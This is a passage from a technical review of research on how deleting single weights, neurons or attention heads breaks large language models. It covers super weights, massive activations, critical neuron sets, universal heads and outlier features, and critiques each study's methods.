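| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance. LAMBADA shows the damage most clearly because the model cannot score by guessing among a few options. Removing the super weight shifts probability largely to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

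Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, put the massive activation back in the layer where it normally first appears, and recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. If the weight mattered only because it produces this activation, the model should have recovered fully. The 42% may be too high, because on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the restored model's score equals the intact model's to the second decimal, which is suspicious when the other five recover only partly. Those five alone recover about 31%. The recovery is smaller still when measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where restoring the activation removes only 0.5 of the 5.4 nats per token that the deletion adds.

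So the weight may do something else as well. It multiplies neuron 7003 at every token, so deleting it also changes coordinate 3968 at ordinary tokens, where there is no massive activation to restore. The repair may also have been incomplete. Llama 2 7B has massive activations at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If Llama-7B does too, restoring a single value would leave the other one damaged.

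The deletion also doesn't remove the massive activation entirely. It shrinks by about 75%, so other weights must supply the rest.

### Replication, and a search that found nothing

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in July 2026 on five models for which they had coordinates from spike detection, and all five collapsed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, from 13.09 to 47,951, and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. It rose from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini and became infinite in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They credit Yu and colleagues with all the coordinates, although neither the list in Yu and colleagues' paper nor the copy Apple put online includes Llama 3 8B.

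Only the Mistral result comes from deleting a single weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in each OLMo model, three in Llama 3 8B and six in Phi-3-mini, so their results for these models don't show whether zeroing any one of the weights would have been enough to break the model.

Subramanian and colleagues had no super weight coordinates for five more models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B), so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projection matrices instead. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed in any of the five. They conclude that super weights are not universal.

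Zeroing the two largest weights doesn't support that conclusion, because the same test would have missed Llama-7B's super weight, which is smaller than several of the model's other weights. Subramanian and colleagues concede in an appendix that large magnitude is not enough to identify a super weight, and that searching for spikes may find weights that ranking by size misses.

The negative result for Llama 3.1 8B is particularly doubtful because its close relative Llama 3 8B collapsed, and critical positions often stay the same from one version of a model to the next. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B at the same coordinates after instruction tuning. Qin and colleagues identified seven critical neurons in Llama 3.3 70B, and silencing the same seven in Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B raised those models' perplexities from below 5 to more than 20 million.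 Zeroing the three Llama 3 8B coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B would be an obvious next step.

Three of the other unaffected models, the two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5 1.5B, also collapse in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, who used the instruction-tuned versions. But those collapses required removing several neurons, so they don't show that any single weight is essential. Some models may well have no super weight. Wesel's mixture-of-experts models are better evidence for this than the search by magnitude, since Wesel at least looked for spikes and deleted the weights they pointed to.

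### Repairing OLMo-1B with one row

In an informal experiment on a laptop, an independent researcher deleted one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, the one at row 1764 and column 1710, and then tried to repair the model without restoring that weight. The deletion raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued by repeating "the ocean".

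The researcher trained one vector of adjustments to row 1764 for 400 steps to reproduce the intact model's predictions, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Perplexity fell to 25.2, which removed about 93% of the added loss, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

Training repaired the model by changing other weights in the row, rather than restoring only the missing one. The vector of adjustments was only weakly aligned with the original row (cosine similarity 0.13) and had nearly three times its norm. Keeping only the 16 largest adjustments made the repair much worse, so it depended on many weights.

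This suggests that the other neurons feeding coordinate 1764 already carried enough information to perform most of the super weight's function, although the trained model did not use them that way. The model could learn a replacement in 400 steps, but nothing compensated for the weight immediately after its deletion. The second super weight, in the same row, was intact throughout and did not prevent the collapse. The experiment covers only one model and a small sample of text.

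Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 61% to chance, about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projection matrices instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. They describe the failure as specific to super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so nearly all the large weights they trained were not super weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training large weights in isolation than about super weights.

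### Searching for critical sets of neurons

Qin and colleagues look for neurons that break a model together. Their search has two stages. In the first, they add random noise to the vectors of a 30-token Wikipedia text before the first layer, run the model, and record how far each neuron's value moves. They repeat this K = 100 times and score neuron s by its average movement:

Imp(s) = (1/K) · Σ | A(s) − Ã(s, r) |, summed over runs r

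A(s) is the value with clean input, and Ã(s, r) is the value in noisy run r. In the second stage, they zero the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity has risen tenfold. The neurons zeroed by then form the critical set.

The sets of critical neurons hardly depend on the text. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 16 texts in five languages all led to a set of three neurons. Texts shorter than about ten tokens gave unstable results. These neurons, mostly down-matrix outputs, cluster in the first few and last few layers.

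The damage is obvious in generated text. With its seven critical neurons silenced, Llama 3.3 70B printed only backslashes when asked for the capital of France. It scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, including multiple-choice ones on which guessing would score above zero. These benchmarks required a written answer, whereas OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy when it only had to choose among fixed options.

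Removing three critical neurons breaks Qwen2.5-72B, in which Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion neurons. That total far exceeds the number of feed-forward products, and even the outputs of all the weight matrices together come to only about 7 million. The paper defines a neuron by a layer and an index, which doesn't explain the total. They may have counted the same outputs again at every token of a text. In their conference slides, they call the resulting rate, around 10⁻⁸, a share of "total parameters", but three parameters out of 72 billion would be 4 × 10⁻¹¹. It is more meaningful to give the three neurons as a share of the down matrices' outputs, of which there are about 655,000.

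### Four neurons that fail only together

For two small models, Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four critical neurons they had found. The table gives the range of perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons silenced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
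| All four | 1.6 million | 390,000 |

In the 1B model, the increases in loss from silencing each of the four neurons separately sum to 0.09 nats. Silencing all four together adds 11.4 nats, more than 100 times as much. Any one of the four is enough to keep the model working, though not as well as with all four.

One possible explanation is normalisation. In the simplified residual stream from the previous section, deleting both large values made the small ones about 95 times larger after normalisation. Deleting only the larger one would just double them, because the other still accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. Several sources of massive activations could compensate for one another in this way, so that the model fails only when the last one is removed. This is only a hypothesis, because Qin and colleagues did not test whether their four neurons contribute to massive activations.

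Lu and colleagues provide some support for this. Removing four down-matrix outputs, two in layer 2 and two in layer 31, is enough to break LLaVA-1.5, an image-describing model whose language part is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B creates its massive activations in two coordinates in layer 2 and cancels them in layer 31, so the match in number and position is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The results of partial silencing also fit to some extent. Qin and colleagues multiplied the values of the seven critical neurons in Llama 3.3 70B by a constant.

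| Multiplier | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (silenced) | 3.9 million |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of all seven neurons does far less damage than removing them. This makes sense if their size matters most, because a vector's length doesn't depend on signs, but it would be strange if the neurons carried information. The collapse at 0.3 is harder to explain. In the simplified example, even cutting the large values to a tenth changed little, so the explanation works only if the values in this model are much less dominant.

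Qin and colleagues prefer to explain the collapse as an information bottleneck, because the down matrix compresses a long vector into a shorter one. But the compression ratio is the same in every layer, so it can't explain why critical neurons cluster near the two ends of the network. They also argue against a role for normalisation, because a statistic they computed from it changed by exactly zero in every layer after they silenced the neurons. Since the model's outputs changed completely, an exact zero more likely means that the statistic could not detect the change. They also removed normalisation from one layer at a time and the silenced model stayed broken, but all the other layers still had normalisation. They do rule out numerical error convincingly, since the collapse is the same at three levels of precision.

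### Whether the search finds the smallest set

The test of all combinations shows that no smaller group within the four neurons breaks either Llama 3.2 model. A smaller set elsewhere in the network, such as a different pair of neurons or even a single weight, might still do so, and a search that goes down one ranked list would not find it. The search also never drops a neuron after adding it, so a larger set may include neurons that contribute nothing.

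Results on Phi-3-mini suggest that the same fault can count as 13 neurons, six weights or two neurons, depending on the search and the unit. Qin and colleagues needed 13 neurons to break the model. Yu and colleagues list six super weights, and Subramanian and colleagues broke the model by deleting those six. The weights lie in six rows of the down matrix, so silencing the six corresponding outputs would remove their effect and probably break the model too. They lie in only two columns, so removing two feed-forward products would also remove the effect of all six.

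The ranking can matter even more. To break InstructBLIP, another image-describing model, Lu and colleagues had to silence between 1,000 and 14,400 down-matrix outputs, depending on what the pictures showed. They suggest that its architecture is more robust than LLaVA's. But InstructBLIP's language part is a fine-tuned Llama-7B, and removing one weight breaks Llama-7B. Unless the fine-tuning or the image inputs removed this weakness, silencing a single output, coordinate 3968 in layer 3, should have been enough.

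A likely reason is that Lu and colleagues ranked neurons differently in the two models. They used the size of the activation alone for LLaVA, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied it by the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a very small change. Gradients are a poor guide if the damage begins only after a large change. In Llama 3.3 70B, reducing the critical neurons' activations by a fifth does no harm, so their gradients may well be close to zero even though silencing them is catastrophic. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a minimal set.

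Ranking neurons by activation size has given contradictory results. It failed in the three large models of Qin and colleagues, even with 1,000 neurons silenced, but it found the four outputs in LLaVA. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, also use activation strength, looking for neurons that are highly active across many kinds of task. They report that removing a very small subset of these makes a wide range of models collapse. Averaging over tasks may help because it favours neurons that are active on every input.

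The search also affects where the critical parts seem to be. Qin and colleagues conclude that only the outputs of the down matrices are critical, because silencing the top 1,000 neurons in the gate and up matrices did what they call mild damage. But in Llama 3.2 3B, silencing those neurons raised perplexity 37-fold, from 13.5 to 498, which exceeds their own threshold for a collapse. Lu and colleagues broke LLaVA by silencing five outputs of the gate matrix. A super weight connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and removing either the neuron or the coordinate removes the weight's effect.

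### One indispensable part, or a set with backups

The single weight in Llama-7B and the four neurons in Llama 3.2 1B are probably two different kinds of weakness. Silencing one of the four neurons removes a whole row of weights, yet the model still works after losing any three of the four rows. Those rows therefore probably do not contain a super weight, although one could exist elsewhere in the model.

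A part is indispensable if removing it alone is catastrophic. A set has internal backups if removing the whole set is catastrophic but keeping any one member prevents the collapse. OLMo-1B contains an indispensable part, since deleting one of its two super weights ruins the model even when the other remains. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size, contains a set with internal backups.

Deleting parts one at a time will reveal the weakness in OLMo-1B but not the one in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing any one of the four neurons alone has almost no effect. Testing every combination is infeasible because Llama 3.2 1B has 32,768 down-matrix outputs, which form about 5 × 10¹⁶ groups of four. Any search for such sets must therefore rely on a ranking, and if it finds nothing, the model may still contain a set that the ranking missed.

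## Whether any single attention head is indispensable

Removing one of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads lowers the model's scores on several standard tests to chance, while removing most other heads has little effect. This is the best evidence so far that a single head can matter as much as a super weight, but it comes from test scores rather than perplexity, and the damaged model can still find rhymes.

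### Heads for one task and heads for all text

A head can be essential to one task without mattering much to text prediction in general. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing one of the 16 heads in a transformer's first layer (head 15, counting from 0) lowered accuracy on a probe task from 84% to 60% but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.019 nats. Zeroing that head and three others together cut accuracy to 15% and added 0.117 nats. Zeroing four control heads from the same layer added almost as much loss, 0.096 nats, but did not lower accuracy on the task.

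A model's score on a broad benchmark can depend on a single head with a narrow function. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a head in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B that seems to serve one question format. Zeroing it lowers accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly below chance. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag falls by less than two points. A researcher who tested only on MMLU would conclude that the head is indispensable. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar head, but the same search found none in Llama 3.1 8B.

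To be indispensable in the way that a super weight is, a head would have to cause a catastrophic ablation when removed alone.

### The first pruning studies

The view that most heads are expendable goes back to two studies from 2019, both mainly about translation. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model. The encoder processes the source sentence. Only eight removals changed the translation score significantly, and half of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05. They then removed all but the best of the sixteen heads in a single layer. This did little harm in most layers, but it lowered the score by 13.56 points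 in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, through which the translation draws on the source sentence.

Michel and colleagues also removed heads from across the whole network, starting with those estimated to be least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, could lose about 40%. Performance dropped sharply when more were removed. Most heads could therefore be removed individually but not all together, as was also true of the four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B.

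Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained an English–Russian translation model to use fewer heads. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and added a penalty for every open gate. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads closed. On film subtitles, it stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model with only four heads open. The heads that stayed open longest attended to neighbouring words or to grammatically related ones. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence and contributed far more to the predictions than any other head in that layer.

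The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. The result shows that a model can learn to translate with few heads, but not that the original model would still work if it lost 38 heads at once.

Neither study found a single head whose loss ruined the model. But both measured performance on particular tasks, in models far smaller than current ones. Most of their evidence also concerns encoders, which models like Llama and GPT-2 don't have.

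### What removing one head does to general loss

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports some of the few published figures on how single heads affect loss on ordinary text. The table lists the figures for the first layer, with the perplexity ratio calculated on the assumption that the losses are in nats.

| Heads zeroed in the first layer | Loss on ordinary text | Perplexity relative to the intact model |
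|---|---|---|
| None | 1.706 | 1.00 |
| Head 3 | 1.712 | 1.01 |
| Head 6 | 1.740 | 1.03 |
| Head 14 | 1.715 | 1.01 |
| Head 15 | 1.725 | 1.02 |
| All four of these | 1.823 | 1.12 |
| All 16 | 3.963 | 9.55 |

None of the four heads is close to indispensable. The layer's attention as a whole does matter, since removing all of it almost reaches the tenfold threshold. However, the four heads were candidates for the probe task, and the experiment did not remove the other twelve individually.

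Qin and colleagues tested attention as a control for their critical neurons. They ranked individual values inside the attention blocks by the same noise-based score and zeroed the highest-ranked ones. They also zeroed random ones.

| Model | Intact perplexity | Top 100 zeroed | Top 1,000 zeroed | Random 1,000 zeroed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.2 | 24.0 | 109.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.9 | 19.2 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
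| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

Qin and colleagues call all of this damage mild. That is fair for the Llama models, where silencing the four critical neurons does far more damage, but less fair for Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose perplexity rose sixfold. The ranking also seems unreliable here, because in Llama 3.2 1B the random values did more damage on average than the top-ranked ones.

The experiment did not remove whole heads, so it doesn't show whether any single head is indispensable. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, each of which outputs 64 numbers. If the 1,000 values were spread evenly across the heads, each would lose about two of its 64.

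Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether a model retrained from a different random start develops the same heads. They trained 26 architectures several times each, the largest the size of GPT-2 small. To score a head's stability, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each retrained model, and averaged the similarities. They also zeroed every head of one model, one at a time, and recorded the change in perplexity on 100 prompts.

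The paper reports how the change in perplexity from removing a head correlates with that head's stability within each layer, but not how large the changes are. The correlations are small and noisy, but they suggest that in later layers, the heads that vary most between training runs tend to matter more. They can't show whether any head is indispensable, because they would be the same if every change in perplexity were a thousand times larger.

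*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the removal of heads in two larger models, with 3B and 7B parameters. The study ranked the heads by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each head helps or hinders a task. On two tasks, predicting string literals and predicting end-of-line tokens, accuracy collapsed only after roughly 100 to 400 heads were removed, and removing a few heads often improved it.

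The paper suggests that several circuits compete to do each task, and that the collapse comes when the last one fails. However, some of the heads that supposedly hinder a task may instead be needed for all text. In the 3B model, removing 100 heads that supposedly hindered the string task caused a collapse, while it took 200 of the supposedly helpful ones. Measuring general loss at the point of collapse would help decide between the two explanations.

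There appear to be no published head-by-head perplexity results for Pythia, or for any current model with billions of parameters. Obtaining them would not take much compute. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ran 1,024 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B for a single task, each with a different head removed. Repeating those runs on a sample of ordinary text would give the perplexity results for that model.

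### Universal heads in Llama and Qwen

While searching for task-specific heads, the same researchers kept finding a few heads that affected many tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls these universal heads. The table shows the effect of zeroing any one of the three it identifies in Llama 3.1 8B. HumanEval and MBPP both test the ability to write short programs.

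| Test (accuracy, %) | Intact | Layer 2, head 29 removed | Layer 2, head 31 removed | Layer 1, head 31 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 0 | 44.8 | 32.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 46.9 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 23.2 | 67.8 | 63.6 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 64.6 |

Head 29 of the second layer is the strongest candidate for an indispensable head. Without it, the model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answers every MBPP problem with the same function for testing prime numbers. On multiple-choice tests, the model assigns extremely low probability to all the options, which is also consistent with a sharp rise in perplexity. By comparison, removing five random heads lowered the score by about six points on GSM8K and less than three on the other tests.

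The intact rhyming score is the main evidence against a complete collapse, because a model that printed gibberish could not supply rhyming words. Perhaps the damaged model can still produce a suitable word or two but can't sustain a longer text. Removing either of the other two heads causes more selective damage. Without head 31 of the second layer, the MMLU score is unchanged, and the model scores zero on one programming test but keeps most of its score on the other. This looks more like trouble with certain formats than a general loss of language.

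The smaller Llama 3.2 models have universal heads in similar positions. Removing the most damaging one in each model leaves HellaSwag accuracy at 29.5% in the 1B model, 28.2% in the 3B and 30.0% in the 8B, and MMLU accuracy close to chance in all three. The larger models lose more points only because they scored higher before the removal. So within this family, dependence on a single head doesn't weaken between 1 and 8 billion parameters, even though that head is one of 512 in the smallest model and one of 1,024 in the largest. However, the three cases aren't independent, because Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8B one, and they may have inherited its heads.

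The universal heads found in Qwen2.5 are less general. Zeroing head 3 of the first layer in the 7B model lowered scores by about 40 points in mathematics and 44 in programming, but only 5 on a set of general tests. The corresponding removal in the 14B model lowered the general score by 2 points. The search found no universal head in Qwen2.5 3B.

It isn't clear why a few early heads matter so much. The first-layer head in the table attends overwhelmingly to the start token, and the paper suggests that it may help attention sinks to form. The second-layer heads may have a related role. They act just before the second layer's feed-forward block, and in Llama 2 7B that block creates massive activations. If Llama 3.1 8B works the same way, zeroing one of these heads might turn the first token's vector away from the direction that the block amplifies. The model would then lose its massive activations,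 which would damage its performance on every task.

This is speculation, but a simple test would be to check whether the massive activations survive the removal. Another would be mean ablation, which should be almost harmless if the head only adds a constant. The paper compares the two methods only for task-specific heads.

### Grouped-query attention as a bottleneck

All the models in that study use grouped-query attention, so a researcher can also disable several query heads at once by zeroing the values they share.

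Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design affects how models depend on their heads more than size does. The paper compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. There are three tasks:

- **Recipient:** given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something away, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The score is the difference between the two names' logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities.
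- **Induction:** a sequence of random tokens contains a pair A B and later A again, and the model has to predict B.
- **Facts:** the model completes statements such as the capital of a country. Each family has its own set of shared facts, which all three of its models know: 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

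| Model | Recipient | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

At first sight, Qwen2.5 depends on far fewer heads than Pythia, whatever the size of the model. But the two columns of counts do not use the same unit. One removal in Pythia silences one head, while one removal in Qwen2.5 silences six or seven query heads. On the recipient task, then, Qwen2.5 fails after losing six or seven query heads and Pythia after losing only two to five. On induction, six removals in Qwen2.5 7B could silence as many as 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. (The number could be lower if some removals belong to the same set.)

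Only the shared facts show a gap too wide for the size of the unit to explain. But Pythia isn't always diffuse. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all 357 facts it knew, rather than the 84 shared ones, four removals were enough.

The Pythia induction results also show how hard it is to infer a trend with model size from raw head counts. The number of heads rises from 22 to 28, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that the circuit becomes more distributed, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. On the other two tasks, the counts first fall and then rise.

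#### A circuit for facts, or something every task needs

According to the paper's text, zeroing one set of values in the first layer of Qwen2.5 removes 97.2% of the 1.5B model's factual accuracy and 92.8% of the 7B model's, but only 36.4% of the 0.5B model's. However, a table caption gives the same percentages for removing all attention heads in the layer. The exact figures may therefore describe the whole layer, although the removal counts indicate that zeroing one set is enough to destroy at least 80% of the accuracy.

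Venkatesh treats the first-layer set as a bottleneck in the circuit for factual recall. That would require the model's other abilities to survive the set's removal, but the paper doesn't report perplexity on ordinary text. If perplexity also rises sharply, the model needs the set for more than factual recall, and recall fails as part of a general breakdown.

Several results suggest that the most important heads are infrastructure that supports every task. In both the 1.5B and the 7B model, the same set of keys and values matters most for the recipient task and for facts, although the tasks have little in common. The universal head in Qwen2.5 7B belongs to this set, and removing that head alone greatly damages performance in mathematics and programming. The induction task gives a different top head, but Venkatesh apparently ranked heads for that task by how much attention they pay to the correct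 earlier token, and a head that supports every task needn't score well on that measure.

In the control experiments, removing a random head from the middle of the network did no harm on the recipient task, and removals in other layers did not reduce factual accuracy in the 1.5B model. These controls show that the damage is specific to the first layer, but it may not be limited to facts, since every later layer depends on the first layer's output.

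The recipient task does not settle whether the removal causes a general breakdown. After the removal, the 1.5B model's logit difference went from 1.37 in favour of the right name to 1.03 in favour of the wrong one. This may be evidence against a breakdown, since a model producing noise should show no clear preference. But the wrong name appears twice in the sentence, the second time close to the end, so a damaged model that tends to repeat recent words would also prefer it.

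The evidence against complete collapse is stronger for the 7B model, which lost only 5 points on general tests when its universal head was removed. That head is one of seven query heads in the set, and removing all seven may be much worse.

#### The smallest Qwen model and the choice of families

The paper gives two incompatible results for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Its table lists one head as the number that must be removed to cause 80% damage on facts, and one sentence repeats this for all three Qwen2.5 models, but a later sentence gives eight for the 0.5B model. Eight is more plausible, because the model keeps 12.7% accuracy even after losing all attention in both the first layer and the fifth, where the most important head is. Removing a single head is therefore unlikely to come close to 80% damage.

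The discrepancy matters because Venkatesh claims that factual recall goes through an abrupt "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, after which it depends on one bottleneck. If one removal were enough at every size, the number of removals would show no transition. If the correct number is eight, the models do differ, but three models are too few to show that the change is abrupt or that size causes it.

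The differences between the families are also hard to attribute to attention design. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Qwen2.5's training data contained up to 18 trillion, about 60 times as many. The families use different tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh also prompted Pythia with sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 with questions to answer.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and proposes comparing matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. That comparison would also need to silence the same number of query heads in each model. Otherwise the grouped model would look more fragile simply because each removal silences more of its query heads.

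## Whether the damage shrinks in larger models

Every comparison between model sizes has the same problem as counting heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Whether a large model appears more robust than a small one can depend on what researchers remove, how much of it they remove, what they replace it with and how they measure the damage.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison takes models from one family, removes the same number of the same kind of unit from each, and uses the same replacement value. It then compares the log perplexity ratio:

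added loss = ln( perplexity after ablation / perplexity before )

The result is in nats per token. A ratio is fairer than a difference because larger models start from lower perplexities.

Accuracy is a poorer measure because a wrecked model scores near chance whatever its size.

Removing the same number of neurons from a larger model removes a smaller share of them. Five neurons are 0.035% of a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, which has 14,336 per layer, and 0.009% in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 53,248. Removing equal shares would suit a study of how far one can prune a network. The number removed is the relevant measure for whether a handful of parts can break a large model.

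### Outlier features and the 6.7-billion threshold

The first well-known evidence on model size concerned outlier features, the coordinates that are large at many tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied them in *LLM.int8()* because they interfered with quantization, the storage of a model's numbers in fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit method scales a whole matrix so that its largest entry becomes 127, then rounds every entry to an integer. If the largest entry is 60, the steps are about 0.47 wide, and entries with magnitude below about 0.24 become zero.

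This rounding raised perplexity on web text from 13.3 to 14.6 in a 6.7-billion-parameter model and from 12.5 to 19.1 in a 13-billion-parameter model, leaving the larger model worse than the smaller one. Keeping the outlier coordinates at 16 bits and scaling the rest more finely removed the damage.

Dettmers and colleagues reported that outlier features spread abruptly between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, from about 65% of layers to all of them and from 35% of tokens to 75%. But the models at those two sizes come from different families. The smaller is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the larger is one of five that Meta trained. The pattern is less clear among Meta's five models.

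| Meta model | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Largest attention weight, intact | Largest attention weight, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | 32% | 24% |
| 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | 39% | 15% |
| 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | 45% | 13% |
| 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | 35% | 13% |
| 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | 37% | 16% |

Outliers affect fewer layers and tokens at 2.7B parameters than at 1.3B, but far more at 6.7B. Without a model between 2.7B and 6.7B, one can't tell how sudden the increase is.

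Dettmers and colleagues doubted that parameter count was the right variable. When they plotted the share of layers affected by outliers against perplexity instead, the curve looked like a smooth exponential. They concluded that outliers accompany better prediction, which depends only partly on size. However, the steep end of the curve has few points. GPT-J and Meta's 6.7B model have similar perplexities, 13.8 and 13.3, but outliers affect 62% of layers in GPT-J and 100% in Meta's model.

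They also zeroed all of a model's outlier features, at most seven coordinates, which raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, or 1.9 to 2.4 nats of loss. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. They report this range across all the models, not for each size. Their closest comparison by size is the drop in the largest attention weight, which they measured one layer at a time. It fell by 8 points in the smallest Meta model, 32 in the 2.7B, 22 in the 6.7B and 21 in the 13B. By this measure, the models past the supposed threshold depended on their outliers no more than the 2.7B model did.

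Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, replied that a model's sensitivity to rounding depends on training choices as well as size. They trained one 6-billion-parameter architecture from scratch many times, varying the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the dropout (randomly switching off values during training), the limit on gradient size and the 16-bit number format. Storing the trained model in 8 bits reduced performance by 1.36% with weak weight decay and 0.09% with strong. Models trained in bf16, a format with a wider range, were also less sensitive to rounding than those trained in fp16.

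They then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. 8-bit storage reduced its performance on three tasks by 0.01%, compared with about 42% for Meta's OPT-66B.

This is a good counterexample to the claim that every model past 6.7 billion parameters is fragile to rounding, but it explains less about why OPT is fragile. Ahmadian and colleagues quote only losses below 2% from their controlled runs, so none of those settings reproduced anything like OPT's collapse. They also could not confirm the role of outlier features. No coordinate in any of their variants met the usual criterion for an outlier, and when they loosened it, the number of outliers did not clearly correlate with the loss from rounding.

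*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) provides a second counterexample, a redesigned transformer block that kept outliers small in a 7-billion-parameter model while matching the standard design's loss. Peak kurtosis, which measures how much a few coordinates dominate the rest, stayed below 10.

Outlier features are therefore avoidable at the model size where they had seemed universal. But they differ from massive activations, and storing a value imprecisely is a much smaller change than deleting it. Experiments that remove weights, neurons or activations give more direct evidence about fragility.

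### The same few weights or neurons at every size

For single weights, the best-matched pair is OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in each, which raised the loss by 8.2 nats in the 1B model and 8.4 in the 7B model. The damage did not shrink in the larger model, even though two weights are a far smaller share of it.

Yu and colleagues list more super weights for the larger models in the original Llama and OLMo families. However, they list the weights that produce spikes, and breaking a model may not require deleting all of them. In OLMo-7B, deleting two of the four was enough.

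In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) extended the comparison to models with up to 405 billion parameters. They feed a model its start token, find the layer where massive activations arise, and rank that layer's neurons by magnitude. They use the term "massive weights" for the rows of the gate and up matrices that compute the top-ranked neurons. Zeroing one neuron's row in each matrix sets that neuron's output to zero. In all four models that Yu and colleagues also examined, using a different method (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini), the top-ranked neuron is one that a super weight multiplies.

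Oh and colleagues ran two tests on each model. In one they zeroed the rows for the top five neurons, and in the other they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices. The perplexities are averages over Wikipedia, web text and books.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the massive weights | 2 of 32 | 4 of 80 | 6 of 126 |
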